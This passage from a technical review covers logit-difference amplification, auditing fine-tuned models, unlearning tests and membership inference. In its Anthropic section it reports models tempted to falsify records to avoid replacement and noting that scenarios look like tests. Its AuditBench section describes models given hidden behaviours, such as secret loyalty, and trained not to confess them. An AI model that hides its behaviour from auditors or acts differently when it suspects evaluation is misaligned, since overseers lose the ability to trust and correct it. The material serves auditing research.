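Reichherzer and colleagues found a way to correct for the exaggeration. They studied Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning it to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Fine-tuning made this failure rarer, so they reversed the difference and moved from the fine-tuned model through the base model and beyond. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the base model is at 0, and failures become more common as the number rises.

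Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line. One can measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line back:

log(rate at target) ≈ log(rate measured) − slope × distance to target

Suppose 10% of the outputs fail at a strength of 4 and the failure rate grows sevenfold with each unit of strength. The base model's estimated failure rate is then 10% divided by 7⁴, or about 1 in 24,000. The fine-tuned model is one unit lower in strength, so its estimated rate is about 1 in 168,000.

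A single batch of 1,024 outputs, all generated at one strength, is enough to compute both numbers. For each failed output, the two models' logits determine how fast the probability of that exact text grows with the strength, and the slope is the average of these growth rates. To choose that strength, Reichherzer and colleagues first ran a scan that measures only the divergence from the base model and doesn't require anyone to label outputs.

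Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 outputs, so measuring their rates by ordinary sampling would take hundreds of thousands of samples. The agreement is strong evidence that amplified samples contain information about true rates, although all the experiments used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Nobody seems to have tried the same for claims from a corpus, where it is harder to define what counts as an instance.

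The study also gives a reason to be careful with the content of amplified text. When the model wrote whole functions, it could fail in several ways. For two of the twelve rates measured on these tasks, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs that the unamplified model had written. The estimated rates were still close, at 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct counts. Amplification had produced the right kind of failure, but in forms that the unamplified model didn't produce, or produced too rarely to appear in the direct count.

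### Use at Anthropic

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in 2025, describes using amplification to study how the model's behaviour had changed, not to identify a corpus. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with a snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training.

Some of the prompts were artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Compared with the earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often wrote that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made this remark even more frequent and often moved it earlier in the answer. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both treated the scenario as real, but at α = 1 the amplified model wrote that the scenario appeared designed to put pressure on it.

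Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. That is possible, but the example would look the same if training had made remarks about tests more likely in every context. One could check by amplifying the model's answers to ordinary requests. If the model also called those requests tests, the remark would reflect a general tendency rather than a judgement about the scenario.

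On other prompts, the amplified model most notably became blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and suggests that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Here amplification previewed what more of the same training might do.

### Recovering claims from near-empty openings

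The Goodfire and Anthropic researchers used prompts on subjects they had chosen. An auditor who knows nothing about the corpus has no obvious prompt to use. Brzozowski and colleagues therefore start their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, from an empty string or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). They also leave out the chat formatting, so the model continues a document instead of answering a user.

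The base model is very uncertain about what comes after an opening like "The", so fine-tuning can change its predictions most there. Consistent with this, *Logit Grafting* found that the difference had the largest effect at uncertain positions.

Brzozowski and colleagues use a strength of 1 and add a plausibility cutoff. At each step, they allow only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. In the playing children example, the most likely token has a probability of 78.7%, so the cutoff is 7.9%. "Cake" and "sand" pass, while the garbled fragment can't appear at any strength. But the cutoff also removes relevant words that are still unlikely after fine-tuning. If "cake" had gone from 0.1% to 5%, a fiftyfold increase, it would have been excluded.

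The method was tested on the 20 false-fact models, with 50 texts of up to 300 tokens generated for each. A language model summarised the texts in one description of the training data, and another graded that description three times on a scale of 1 to 5. A description that named only the general subject earned a 2. A 4 required two to four specific facts, such as names or numbers, and a 5 required at least five.

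The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. For the Gemma model trained on the false account of a drug approval, the description gave the drug's name, the 12–0 committee vote, the 37% reduction in functional decline and the 6.2 months of added survival, all of which the researchers had planted. The Activation Difference Lens, which uses the model's internal activations, averaged 2.42 over the 20 models. For the Gemma model, it identified only medical and regulatory documents.

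Brzozowski and colleagues report that their method did better on 19 of the 20 models, although one of these is a tie in their published scores, with both methods at 4 for Qwen3 1.7B on Roman concrete. The advantage is still large and consistent. The method was also about 170 times as fast on the smaller models, taking 17 seconds on average. When they used a different language model to write the descriptions, all 20 models had average scores of at least 4, so some of the weaker results came from the summary rather than the generated text.

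To find out how much amplification contributed, they varied the strength and the cutoff for two of the base models. The table gives some of the average grades over the five subjects.

| Strength | Gemma 1B, no cutoff | Gemma 1B, cutoff of 0.1 | Qwen 32B, no cutoff | Qwen 32B, cutoff of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
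| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

A strength of 0 means sampling from the fine-tuned model alone. Amplification helps both models, but the near-empty openings already account for part of the result. With no amplification and no cutoff, the grades were 2.84 and 3.13, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.40 and 2.07 on the same two base models. Brzozowski and colleagues stress that Qwen 32B drops to 1.82 without amplification, but that figure includes the cutoff, which hurts this model when there is no amplification to counteract it. The default settings raise Qwen 32B's grade only from 3.13 with plain sampling to 3.49.

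The Gemma results also show the breakdown at high strengths. At a strength of 10, the grade without a cutoff is slightly below that of plain sampling, but with one it is the highest in the table. For Qwen 32B, a strength of 2 with no cutoff works best. Brzozowski and colleagues think the larger model spreads its probability over more words, so the words from the corpus often fall below the cutoff. They could find the best settings only because they knew the planted facts and could grade the results. An auditor would have to try several settings and judge which text looks informative.

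### True claims among invented ones

A high grade means that the description contains planted facts, but the grading rules allow some invented details. An auditor who doesn't have the list of planted facts can't tell which details to discard.

The text from a cake-baking model shows the difficulty. One recipe calls for a quarter cup each of vinegar, olive oil and vanilla extract. The summary reports all three amounts as facts, but the researchers' list of planted claims gives a quarter cup only for the vanilla. Another sample reverses the training documents' recommendation to bake at 450°F, attributing that temperature to traditional recipes and contrasting it with its own research.

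Repetition helps somewhat in identifying random inventions. According to the summary, 450°F appeared more than 15 times across the different openings, so it is unlikely to be one. Asking the fine-tuned and base models directly about the temperature and comparing their answers could then show what the fine-tuned model has learned about it.

### Tests on reasoning datasets

A language model wrote all the false-fact documents, so Brzozowski and colleagues also tried four existing datasets for training and testing reasoning. CLadder contains formal questions about cause and effect. The task in COPA is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event, and the task in Corr2Cause is to decide whether a set of correlations implies a causal claim. TRAM covers dates and times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each dataset and on a mixture of all four, with and without written-out reasoning,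 producing ten models.

Here the grades measured how well the description identified the kind of task and its format, not specific facts.

| Training data | Answers only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 5 | 4 |
| COPA | 5 | 5 |
| Corr2Cause | 5 | 4 |
| TRAM | 5 | 3 |
| All four mixed | 4 | 5 |

The Activation Difference Lens scored 1 or 2 throughout. For CLadder, it led to the conclusion that the model had been trained to certify people for disability benefits. The amplified text instead reproduced CLadder's instruction to answer only yes or no and its made-up variable names, such as "pexu" and "rukz".

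These results extend the method beyond machine-written articles, but the datasets are still easy cases. Nearly every example ends with the same instruction, which gives the model a fixed phrase to learn. The amplified text also recovered the form of the examples better than their content. One sample from the mixed model has the format of a TRAM question, with lettered options and an explanation, but it gives the time from 9:35 in the evening to 7:34 the next morning as more than 11 hours, when it is just under 10. For three of the four datasets with written reasoning, the description did not mention the reasoning.

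When Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the training data of the false-fact models, the activation traces faded quickly. Running Contrastive Decoding Diffing on the models trained on this mixed data would be a harder test, and would show how much the method's success depends on a corpus with a single subject.

### The case of Dr. Elena Rodriguez

Amplified text also contains details that nobody meant to plant. For example, an invented expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared as a baking instructor, a neurologist, a software researcher, a political scientist and a materials engineer. A version of Claude Sonnet wrote the training documents and used the name repeatedly, so the fine-tuned model learned it.

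Brzozowski and colleagues counted how many training documents contained her name and how many of the 200 amplified texts on each subject did.

| Subject | Share of training documents | Share of amplified texts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For the first four subjects in the table, the amplified texts roughly reflect the corpus, except that the figure for Roman concrete is too low. The planted story in that corpus includes another invented scientist, Marina Castelletti, who competes for the same role. The cake corpus doesn't fit this pattern. Its share in the documents is the lowest in the table, but its share in the output is the highest and 98 times as large.

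In an appendix, Brzozowski and colleagues look for an explanation in how the documents were made. One language model wrote the original documents, and a second step reworked and extended them. The second step used Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the records don't show which model wrote the originals for each subject. The file path of the cake corpus contains a date that only the code-comment corpus shares, and the cake claims are in a category of especially blatant falsehoods that includes none of the other four subjects. A different version of the generator may therefore have put the name mainly into the reworked documents, where a search of the originals wouldn't find it. They call this plausible but say they can't confirm it or rule it out from the published files.

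If they are right, the amplified texts were accurate and the 0.5% was measured on the wrong documents. They checked the search, and it found Castelletti in 98.9% of the Roman concrete documents and in none of the others. This shows that the search can find a name, but not that they searched the files the models trained on.

Amplification could also have caused the gap. Suppose that after "Dr." the base model gives "Elena" a probability of 0.1% and the fine-tuned model gives it 2%. If all other names keep their relative probabilities, a strength of 1 raises "Elena" to 29%, provided it passes the cutoff. A name that both models give a probability of 30% stays at about 30%. A name's frequency in the amplified text therefore depends on the probability the base model gave it as well as on how often it occurs in the corpus.

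The effect can't come from a single odd model. Across all 20 models, her name appeared in between 3 and 40 of the 50 texts. The cake models produced 98 such texts in total, so at least three of the four must have used it. Counting the name in text generated from the same openings without amplification would show how much amplification contributes. Fine-tuning on the cake documents with every mention of her removed would show whether the corpus has to contain her name. It may not, since Kocher and colleagues found a rise in words for cats after training on only numbers.

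Whatever the explanation, an auditor can't use amplified text to estimate what proportion of a corpus mentions something. Her name appeared in about half the amplified texts for two corpora, though reportedly 56% of the documents in one mention her and only 0.5% in the other. Results can also vary widely between models trained on the same corpus. Across the four drug-approval models, the number of texts containing the name ranged from 5 to 40 out of 50.

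A repeated name is better evidence of a topic's presence in the corpus than of its share of the corpus. It can also reveal where the documents came from. The summarising model had not seen the training data, but it labelled the data synthetic or made up in 6 of the 20 descriptions. One clue was that the same person appeared as an expert in baking, molecular biology and medieval studies.

### Models trained not to confess

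The 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) are harder to audit than the false-fact models because further training taught them not to admit their behaviour when asked. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and others from conversations that demonstrate it. Sheshadri and colleagues found the models trained on documents easier to audit.

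*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, applies amplification, which it calls adversarial decoding, to all 56. The paper reports that this brings out tokens related to the hidden behaviour that are too unlikely to appear in normal output. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the paper's other method, which keeps only the strongest component of the weight changes from fine-tuning and then questions the resulting model.

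*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about that second method, reports success rates of 85% to 98% on models trained on documents and 18% to 38% on models trained on conversations. The lower rates are about what auditors achieved without the method. In the test, a language model read the answers to 15 prompts and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. This was generous, because one correct guess counted as a success.

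The post suggests that the gap arises because documents describe the behaviour in words the model can later repeat, while conversations only show it. Before the training against confession, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those that had learned from conversations. If this explanation is right, methods that rely on what a model writes about itself will recover a corpus's explicit statements much more easily than the habits its examples teach.

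Adversarial decoding also worked with a model prompted to behave safely as the reference instead of the base model. This would help outsiders, who often don't have the base model. But the difference then includes the effects of both the safety prompt and the training, so a word that becomes more likely may have nothing to do with the target corpus.

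## Training further on a corpus, and trying to remove it

Adding a multiple of the logit difference to a model's logits exaggerates what the model learned from a corpus. Subtracting it should suggest what the model would predict if it had never trained on that corpus. Eldan and Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) used this idea to try to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The model's output changed greatly, but later tests showed that much of the knowledge remained.

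### Finding the tokens tied to the books

Eldan and Russinovich worked with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had already learned a lot about Harry Potter in pretraining. Retraining it without the books was impractical because pretraining had taken 184,000 GPU-hours. Reversing the training, by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, would damage its grasp of ordinary English, because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty would mainly damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is".

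They wanted a generic prediction for each position in the books, meaning the token that a model would predict if it had never read them. As they had no such model, they went in the other direction and trained Llama 2 further on the books and on synthetic articles and discussions about them. The further-trained model turned to Harry Potter at the slightest hint. After "The scar on his", for example, it continued with "forehead". Eldan and Russinovich took the tokens whose logits had risen as the ones tied to the books, and lowered them:

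generic logit = base logit − α × max(0, further-trained logit − base logit)

They set α to 5. The table shows an example for the context "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw".

| Token | Base logit | Further-trained logit | Rise | Generic logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 12 | 3 | −6 |
| her | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

"Her" now has the highest logit and becomes the generic prediction.

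The maximum in the formula makes the result depend on the arbitrary constant in each model's logits. If all three further-trained logits were 2 lower, that model's probabilities would not change, but the generic logits would be 10, 4 and 6, and "Ron" would have the highest. Without the maximum, "her" would have the highest generic logit in both cases. Eldan and Russinovich still got better results with the maximum, perhaps because a short training run barely changes the overall level of the logits.

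### Rank swap and saturation

Suppose instead that the further-trained model has learned that Harry meets Hermione in this scene, not Ron. The logit of "Ron" falls from 10 to 9, while that of "Hermione" rises from 9 to 12. The formula again lowers "Hermione" to −6, but it leaves "Ron" at 10 because that logit didn't rise, so "Ron" beats "her". Among these three tokens, the probability of "Ron" goes up from 72% to 98%. In this rank-swap failure, better knowledge of the books reorders the tokens tied to them, and the formula doesn't lower the token whose logit fell.

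Because of the saturation failure, the comparison is most likely to miss what the base model has learned best, since further training changes those predictions little. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 gave "Ron" and "Hermione" almost all the probability, so further training would hardly raise their logits. If the logit for "Ron" rises from 15 to 15.2, its generic logit is 14, still far above 6 for "her".

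To get around both problems, Eldan and Russinovich replaced about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books with ordinary substitutes. GPT-4 picked out the expressions and suggested the substitutes. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". A model is much less likely to predict "Ron" after reading about Jon. The full procedure takes the base logits from the passage with the substitutes and the further-trained logits from the original passage. If "Ron" has a logit of 4 in the first and 15.2 in the second, the formula gives −52, so saturation no longer keeps its logit high.

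They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to predict the generic tokens while reading the original text. This took about one GPU-hour.

Replacing names can teach the model new errors. From "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", it would learn that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced such errors by leaving repeated names out of the loss and making the substitutes less likely. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later gave the method a theoretical basis. It treats replacing a name as a way to estimate what the model would predict if the facts about that person were different. Unlike the original method, it therefore averages the predictions over several substitute names, since a single one gives only one alternative set of facts, and changes the name back in the predictions.

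The logit comparison was weaker than name replacement, the other half of the method. Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the books by how much its completions revealed about them. With the logit comparison alone, the score never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3", which presumably means 30%. The comparison also failed completely on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", as one would expect from saturation. Name replacement alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it damaged the model's general abilities more.

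### How far the probabilities fell

Eldan and Russinovich followed the next-token probabilities for the prompt "Harry Potter studies" through the final fine-tuning.

| Next token | Before | 40 steps | 80 steps | 100 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 22.4% | 18.3% | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| at | 16.7% | 14.6% | 21.1% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| the | 8.6% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
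| law | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The rise of "law" is a fairly clear sign that the model now treats Harry Potter as an ordinary student. The much larger rise of "the" is harder to interpret. Both "the sciences" and "the dark arts" begin with it, so one would have to score the words that follow. The final zero for "magic" is also rounded, so the actual probability could be 1 in 25,000.

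Across 30 prompts of this kind, the average probability of tokens specific to the books fell from 24.4% to 0.6%. The familiarity score for 300 written completions fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks dropped only slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, going from 57.7% to 55.7%.

The model still revealed some knowledge of Harry Potter. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but placed it in a series called "Harry Hex". Shostack + Friends' *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* records a conversation in which the model correctly explained that a muggle is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series, but named Terry Pratchett as the author. This is only one conversation with a converted copy of the model, but it shows that fine-tuning can break one association and leave a related one intact.

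### Other tests of the same model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the published model much more broadly. They confirmed that its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original's, and it stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But they suspected that this score made the method look more effective than it was. A model has to write words specific to Harry Potter to get a high familiarity score, and the fine-tuning had trained this one to avoid them.

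They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. When the fine-tuned model only had to choose between two answers by writing A or B, most of its gap to the original model disappeared. On questions that required a short written answer, it did better than the original. The avoided vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because short answers often need names from the books. The format probably matters too. Fine-tuning changed how the model continued stories but seems to have had little effect on how it answered questions.

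Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes were as accurate with this model as with the original on easy questions, and slightly less accurate on hard ones. This suggests that the model still contained the knowledge, though a probe may also learn to recognise implausible wrong answers, which requires no knowledge of the books. A comparison with a model that had not been trained on the books would settle this, but no such model was available.

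In another test, they fine-tuned the model on sentences from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the series, its familiarity score was close to that of the original Llama 2. But the sentences may have retaught the model about Harry Potter rather than uncovering knowledge it had retained.

### Training on some facts to recover others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a relearning test designed to avoid this problem. Deeb and Roger used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After applying a removal method to a whole set, they trained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). Training on some of the facts should bring back the others if the model had only learned to withhold them, but not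 if the method had erased them, because learning the year of one event doesn't help with another.

They reported the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model on the untrained facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tested three methods for removing facts from a model, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One reverses the training on the targeted facts while training normally on other text, another disrupts the model's activations on the targeted subject, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. They considered versions that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

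The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 61.6%, so about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing has returned. The recovery is still strong evidence that the methods had mostly hidden the facts.

For invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. Random guessing would give a rate of 28% if the original model scored 90%, so the model recovered very little. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that testing a removal method on newly fine-tuned facts may make it look much more effective than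 it is on knowledge from pretraining.

The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case by fine-tuning birthdays into the first half of a model's layers and then suppressing them by changing only the second half. Suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

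Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that relearning tests can also err in the opposite direction, by making a model seem to retain knowledge it never had. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU dataset. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was created, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors, yet it became significantly better at other questions from the same set. The questions must contain patterns that help with guessing. A relearning test therefore needs a control in which a model that never knew the facts gets the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did check that the birthdays in their test were independent of each other, but such independence is harder to guarantee for real knowledge.

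Retraining on unrelated material avoids most of this objection. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, studied two removal methods on questions about dangerous knowledge and found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the lost performance. Rephrasing a question or giving a few examples in the prompt sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

### Same outputs, different contents

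Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separate output from stored ability more cleanly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until their probabilities were nearly identical. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to match the English-only model in the same way.

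The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two when all three were trained on it. The result was the same for arithmetic models, where the ability to be removed was multiplication and division. So a model may still have kept something from a corpus even if its probabilities closely match those of a model that never saw that corpus. The match was not exact, and the models were small. But the third model had been trained on the same outputs and did not learn Korean quickly, so the difference must come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

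In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well measures based on probabilities detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on material that included facts about the TOFU authors and 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure based on the probability of the right answer gave the higher score to a model with the facts 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, did so 95% of the time. This supports measuring the gap between answers instead of a single probability.

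The truth ratio was less reliable, however, after attempts at removal. Dorna and colleagues retrained models that had been successfully altered according to this measure, and the models' scores recovered much faster than those of a model that had never known the facts. On a scale where 1 means that they recovered no faster, the truth ratio scored 0.43 and the plain probability 0.70.

A method can also make the probability of the right answer too low. If it falls below the level of a model that never saw the text, the unusually low value is itself a trace of the text. For this reason, one method in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues had the best score for forgetting and the worst for privacy. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), which also builds on a logit difference, reports that its altered model reproduced Harry Potter passages less closely than the model had before fine-tuning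 on the books. The paper counts this as success, although the method reduced the similarity further than undoing the fine-tuning would have.

### Looking inside the model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tried to measure what knowledge remains inside a model even when its output doesn't show it. They used three models: one that had learned the facts, one that had never seen them, and one altered by a method meant to remove them. They copied activations from the model that had never seen the facts into the model that had learned them, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They then did the same with activations from the altered model.

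erasure at a layer = fall with activations from the altered model / fall with activations from the model without the facts

In one example, the right answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the model without the facts lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 per token, while those from the altered model lowered it by only 0.30. The ratio of the two gives an erasure score of 0.23, so most of the knowledge was still usable at that layer. The weighted average over the layers was 0.21. A measure based on the Logit Lens gave 0.80, apparently because the removal had changed how the model encoded the fact without destroying it.

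At the last layer, whose activations determine the logits, erasure was still only 0.25, so the probability of the right answer would also have revealed much of the remaining knowledge. In other cases, probabilities can make removal look more complete than it is. One altered model scored 0.875 on tests of whether its outputs resembled those of a model without the facts, but only 0.619 for internal erasure, where 1 would be complete.

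Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 measures in a setup like that of Dorna and colleagues. Their own measure scored 0.971 at distinguishing models with the facts from models without them, against 0.816 for the plain probability and 0.947 for the truth ratio. Its advantage over the truth ratio is small, but it was far more stable when they retrained the altered models. All these results come from invented authors and a model with about a billion parameters, so they may overstate how well the measures work on knowledge from pretraining. Their measure's scale also requires a model that never saw the facts, although without one the measure still ranked 150 altered models in nearly the same order.

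*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the gap. Changing the final part of a model, which turns its internal state into predictions, can remove almost all information about a fact from the output without affecting how much the earlier layers contain.

### What approximate removal was meant to achieve

Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they could "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall the books, a claim that later tests contradict. But they called the method approximate and listed the leaks they had found. They also warned that examining token probabilities might reveal remaining knowledge, and published the model so that others could look for it. Much of their concern was copyright. For a company that wants to stop a chatbot from reciting a novel, the output matters most, and some remaining knowledge of the plot may be harmless. *Obliviate* (2025), a later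 project on which Russinovich worked, explicitly pursues this narrower aim. It prevents word-for-word reproduction and tries to preserve the model's understanding of the text.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating removal and suppression as the same goal. Removal aims to eliminate the influence of certain training data on the weights, while suppression aims to keep certain information out of the output. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but add that this is difficult to verify.

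This is a fair defence of suppression as a goal, but it doesn't fully justify the original experiment. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to imitate a model trained on everything except the books, and such a model would hardly match the original Llama 2 on Harry Potter trivia. The defence also doesn't support using a low probability to argue that a model never learned something.

Removal that withstands relearning seems possible, but it takes far more compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed an ability, damaged the model's weights with random noise, and then trained the damaged model to match the outputs of the suppressed one. At the method's strongest setting, the final model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. This took 60% to 80% of the compute of full retraining, while Eldan and Russinovich used a single GPU-hour.

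## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

The removal experiments showed that a low probability is poor evidence that a model never learned a text. Concluding from a high probability that the model did train on a text has its own risks. Writers who suspect that a developer used their books would like to draw that conclusion, as would researchers who suspect that a model saw the answers to a test. Membership inference means deciding from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members.

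A membership test gives each text a score and flags it as a member of the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. For someone who wants to accuse a developer of using a text, the detection rate at a low false-positive rate matters more. This is the share of members the test flags when its threshold is set to flag only, say, 1% of non-members.

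### Correcting for easy text

The simplest test scores a text by its log-probability, but this mostly measures how easy the text is to predict. A standard copyright notice may average −0.9 per token under any model, while a bakery page that the tested model trained on may average −2.2. The notice scores higher even if this copy of it was never in the training data.

Subtracting a reference model's log-probability corrects for this, as in the measures of memorisation described earlier. If the reference model assigns −0.9 to the notice and −3.0 to the bakery page, their scores are 0 and 0.8, so the bakery page now ranks higher. An unseen bakery page would also score above 0, so setting the threshold still requires held-out pages.

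Some tests don't need a second model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes one that divides the text's loss by its size after compression with zlib, since repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text contains more words to which the model assigns very low probability.

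### The Error Zone score

When the target is a fine-tuned model, its base model is a natural reference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the two models token by token instead of averaging over the whole text. They run both models on the text and keep only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. They then compute

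Error Zone score = sum of all rises in log-probability / sum of all falls in log-probability

where each rise or fall is the change in the correct token's log-probability from the base model to the fine-tuned one. The table shows an example for part of the sentence "The Lindqvist bakery in Umeå opened in 1911."

| Correct token | Fine-tuned model's top guess | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Error position? |
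|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | bakery | −9.0 | −8.4 | +0.6 | yes |
| in | in | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | no |
| Umeå | Stockholm | −4.0 | −3.7 | +0.3 | yes |
| opened | is | −2.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 | yes |

The rises at error positions add up to 0.9 and the falls to 0.1, so the score is 9. A score of 1 would mean that the total rises and falls were equal.

Error positions, where the model's top guess is wrong, are informative because training hardly changes the logit of a token that the model already expects. Ilić and colleagues checked this by counting how often fine-tuning improved the correct token's rank. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, the rank improved at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the top guess was right, it improved at 32% of positions in members and 28% in non-members. In a smaller experiment with another model, the score had an AUC of 0.895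 at error positions and 0.797 at the others.

Dividing rises by falls makes the score independent of scale, which helps because texts full of rare words have large changes in both directions. But the ratio seems less important than the choice of positions. In the same experiment, using the share of changes that were positive as the score instead gave a slightly better AUC, 0.904.

The ratio can also be unstable: if the fall in the example had been 0.01 instead of 0.1, the score would have been 90. This probably matters most for short texts, which have few error positions. When Ilić and colleagues tested texts of varying length, the non-members that the test wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Their main experiments avoided this problem because every text had 128 tokens.

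### Results on fine-tuned models

In the main experiments, each model was fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 texts, then tested on those texts and on 10,000 unseen texts from the same dataset. The table gives the share of fine-tuning texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, fine-tunes a reference model on text generated by the target model.

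| Model and training data | Log-probability alone | Base model's subtracted | SPV-MIA | Error Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 4.1% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, XSum news articles | 5.5% | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 7B with LoRA, AG News | 1.6% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 2 7B with LoRA, Wikipedia | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

For GPT-2, the Error Zone score had an AUC of 0.984 on Wikipedia and 0.993 on XSum, much higher than SPV-MIA's. It also needs only two model runs per text instead of about 42. But in the last row of the table, SPV-MIA had a slightly higher AUC, 0.780 compared with 0.771.

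Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. If an auditor checks 1,000 documents and 10 are members, the test flags about 7 members and 10 non-members at the 66.3% detection rate, so most of the flagged documents were never in the training data. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave about one false alarm, but the detection rate for GPT-2 on Wikipedia then drops to 14.0%. At the same false-positive rate, SPV-MIA detects 1.75%.

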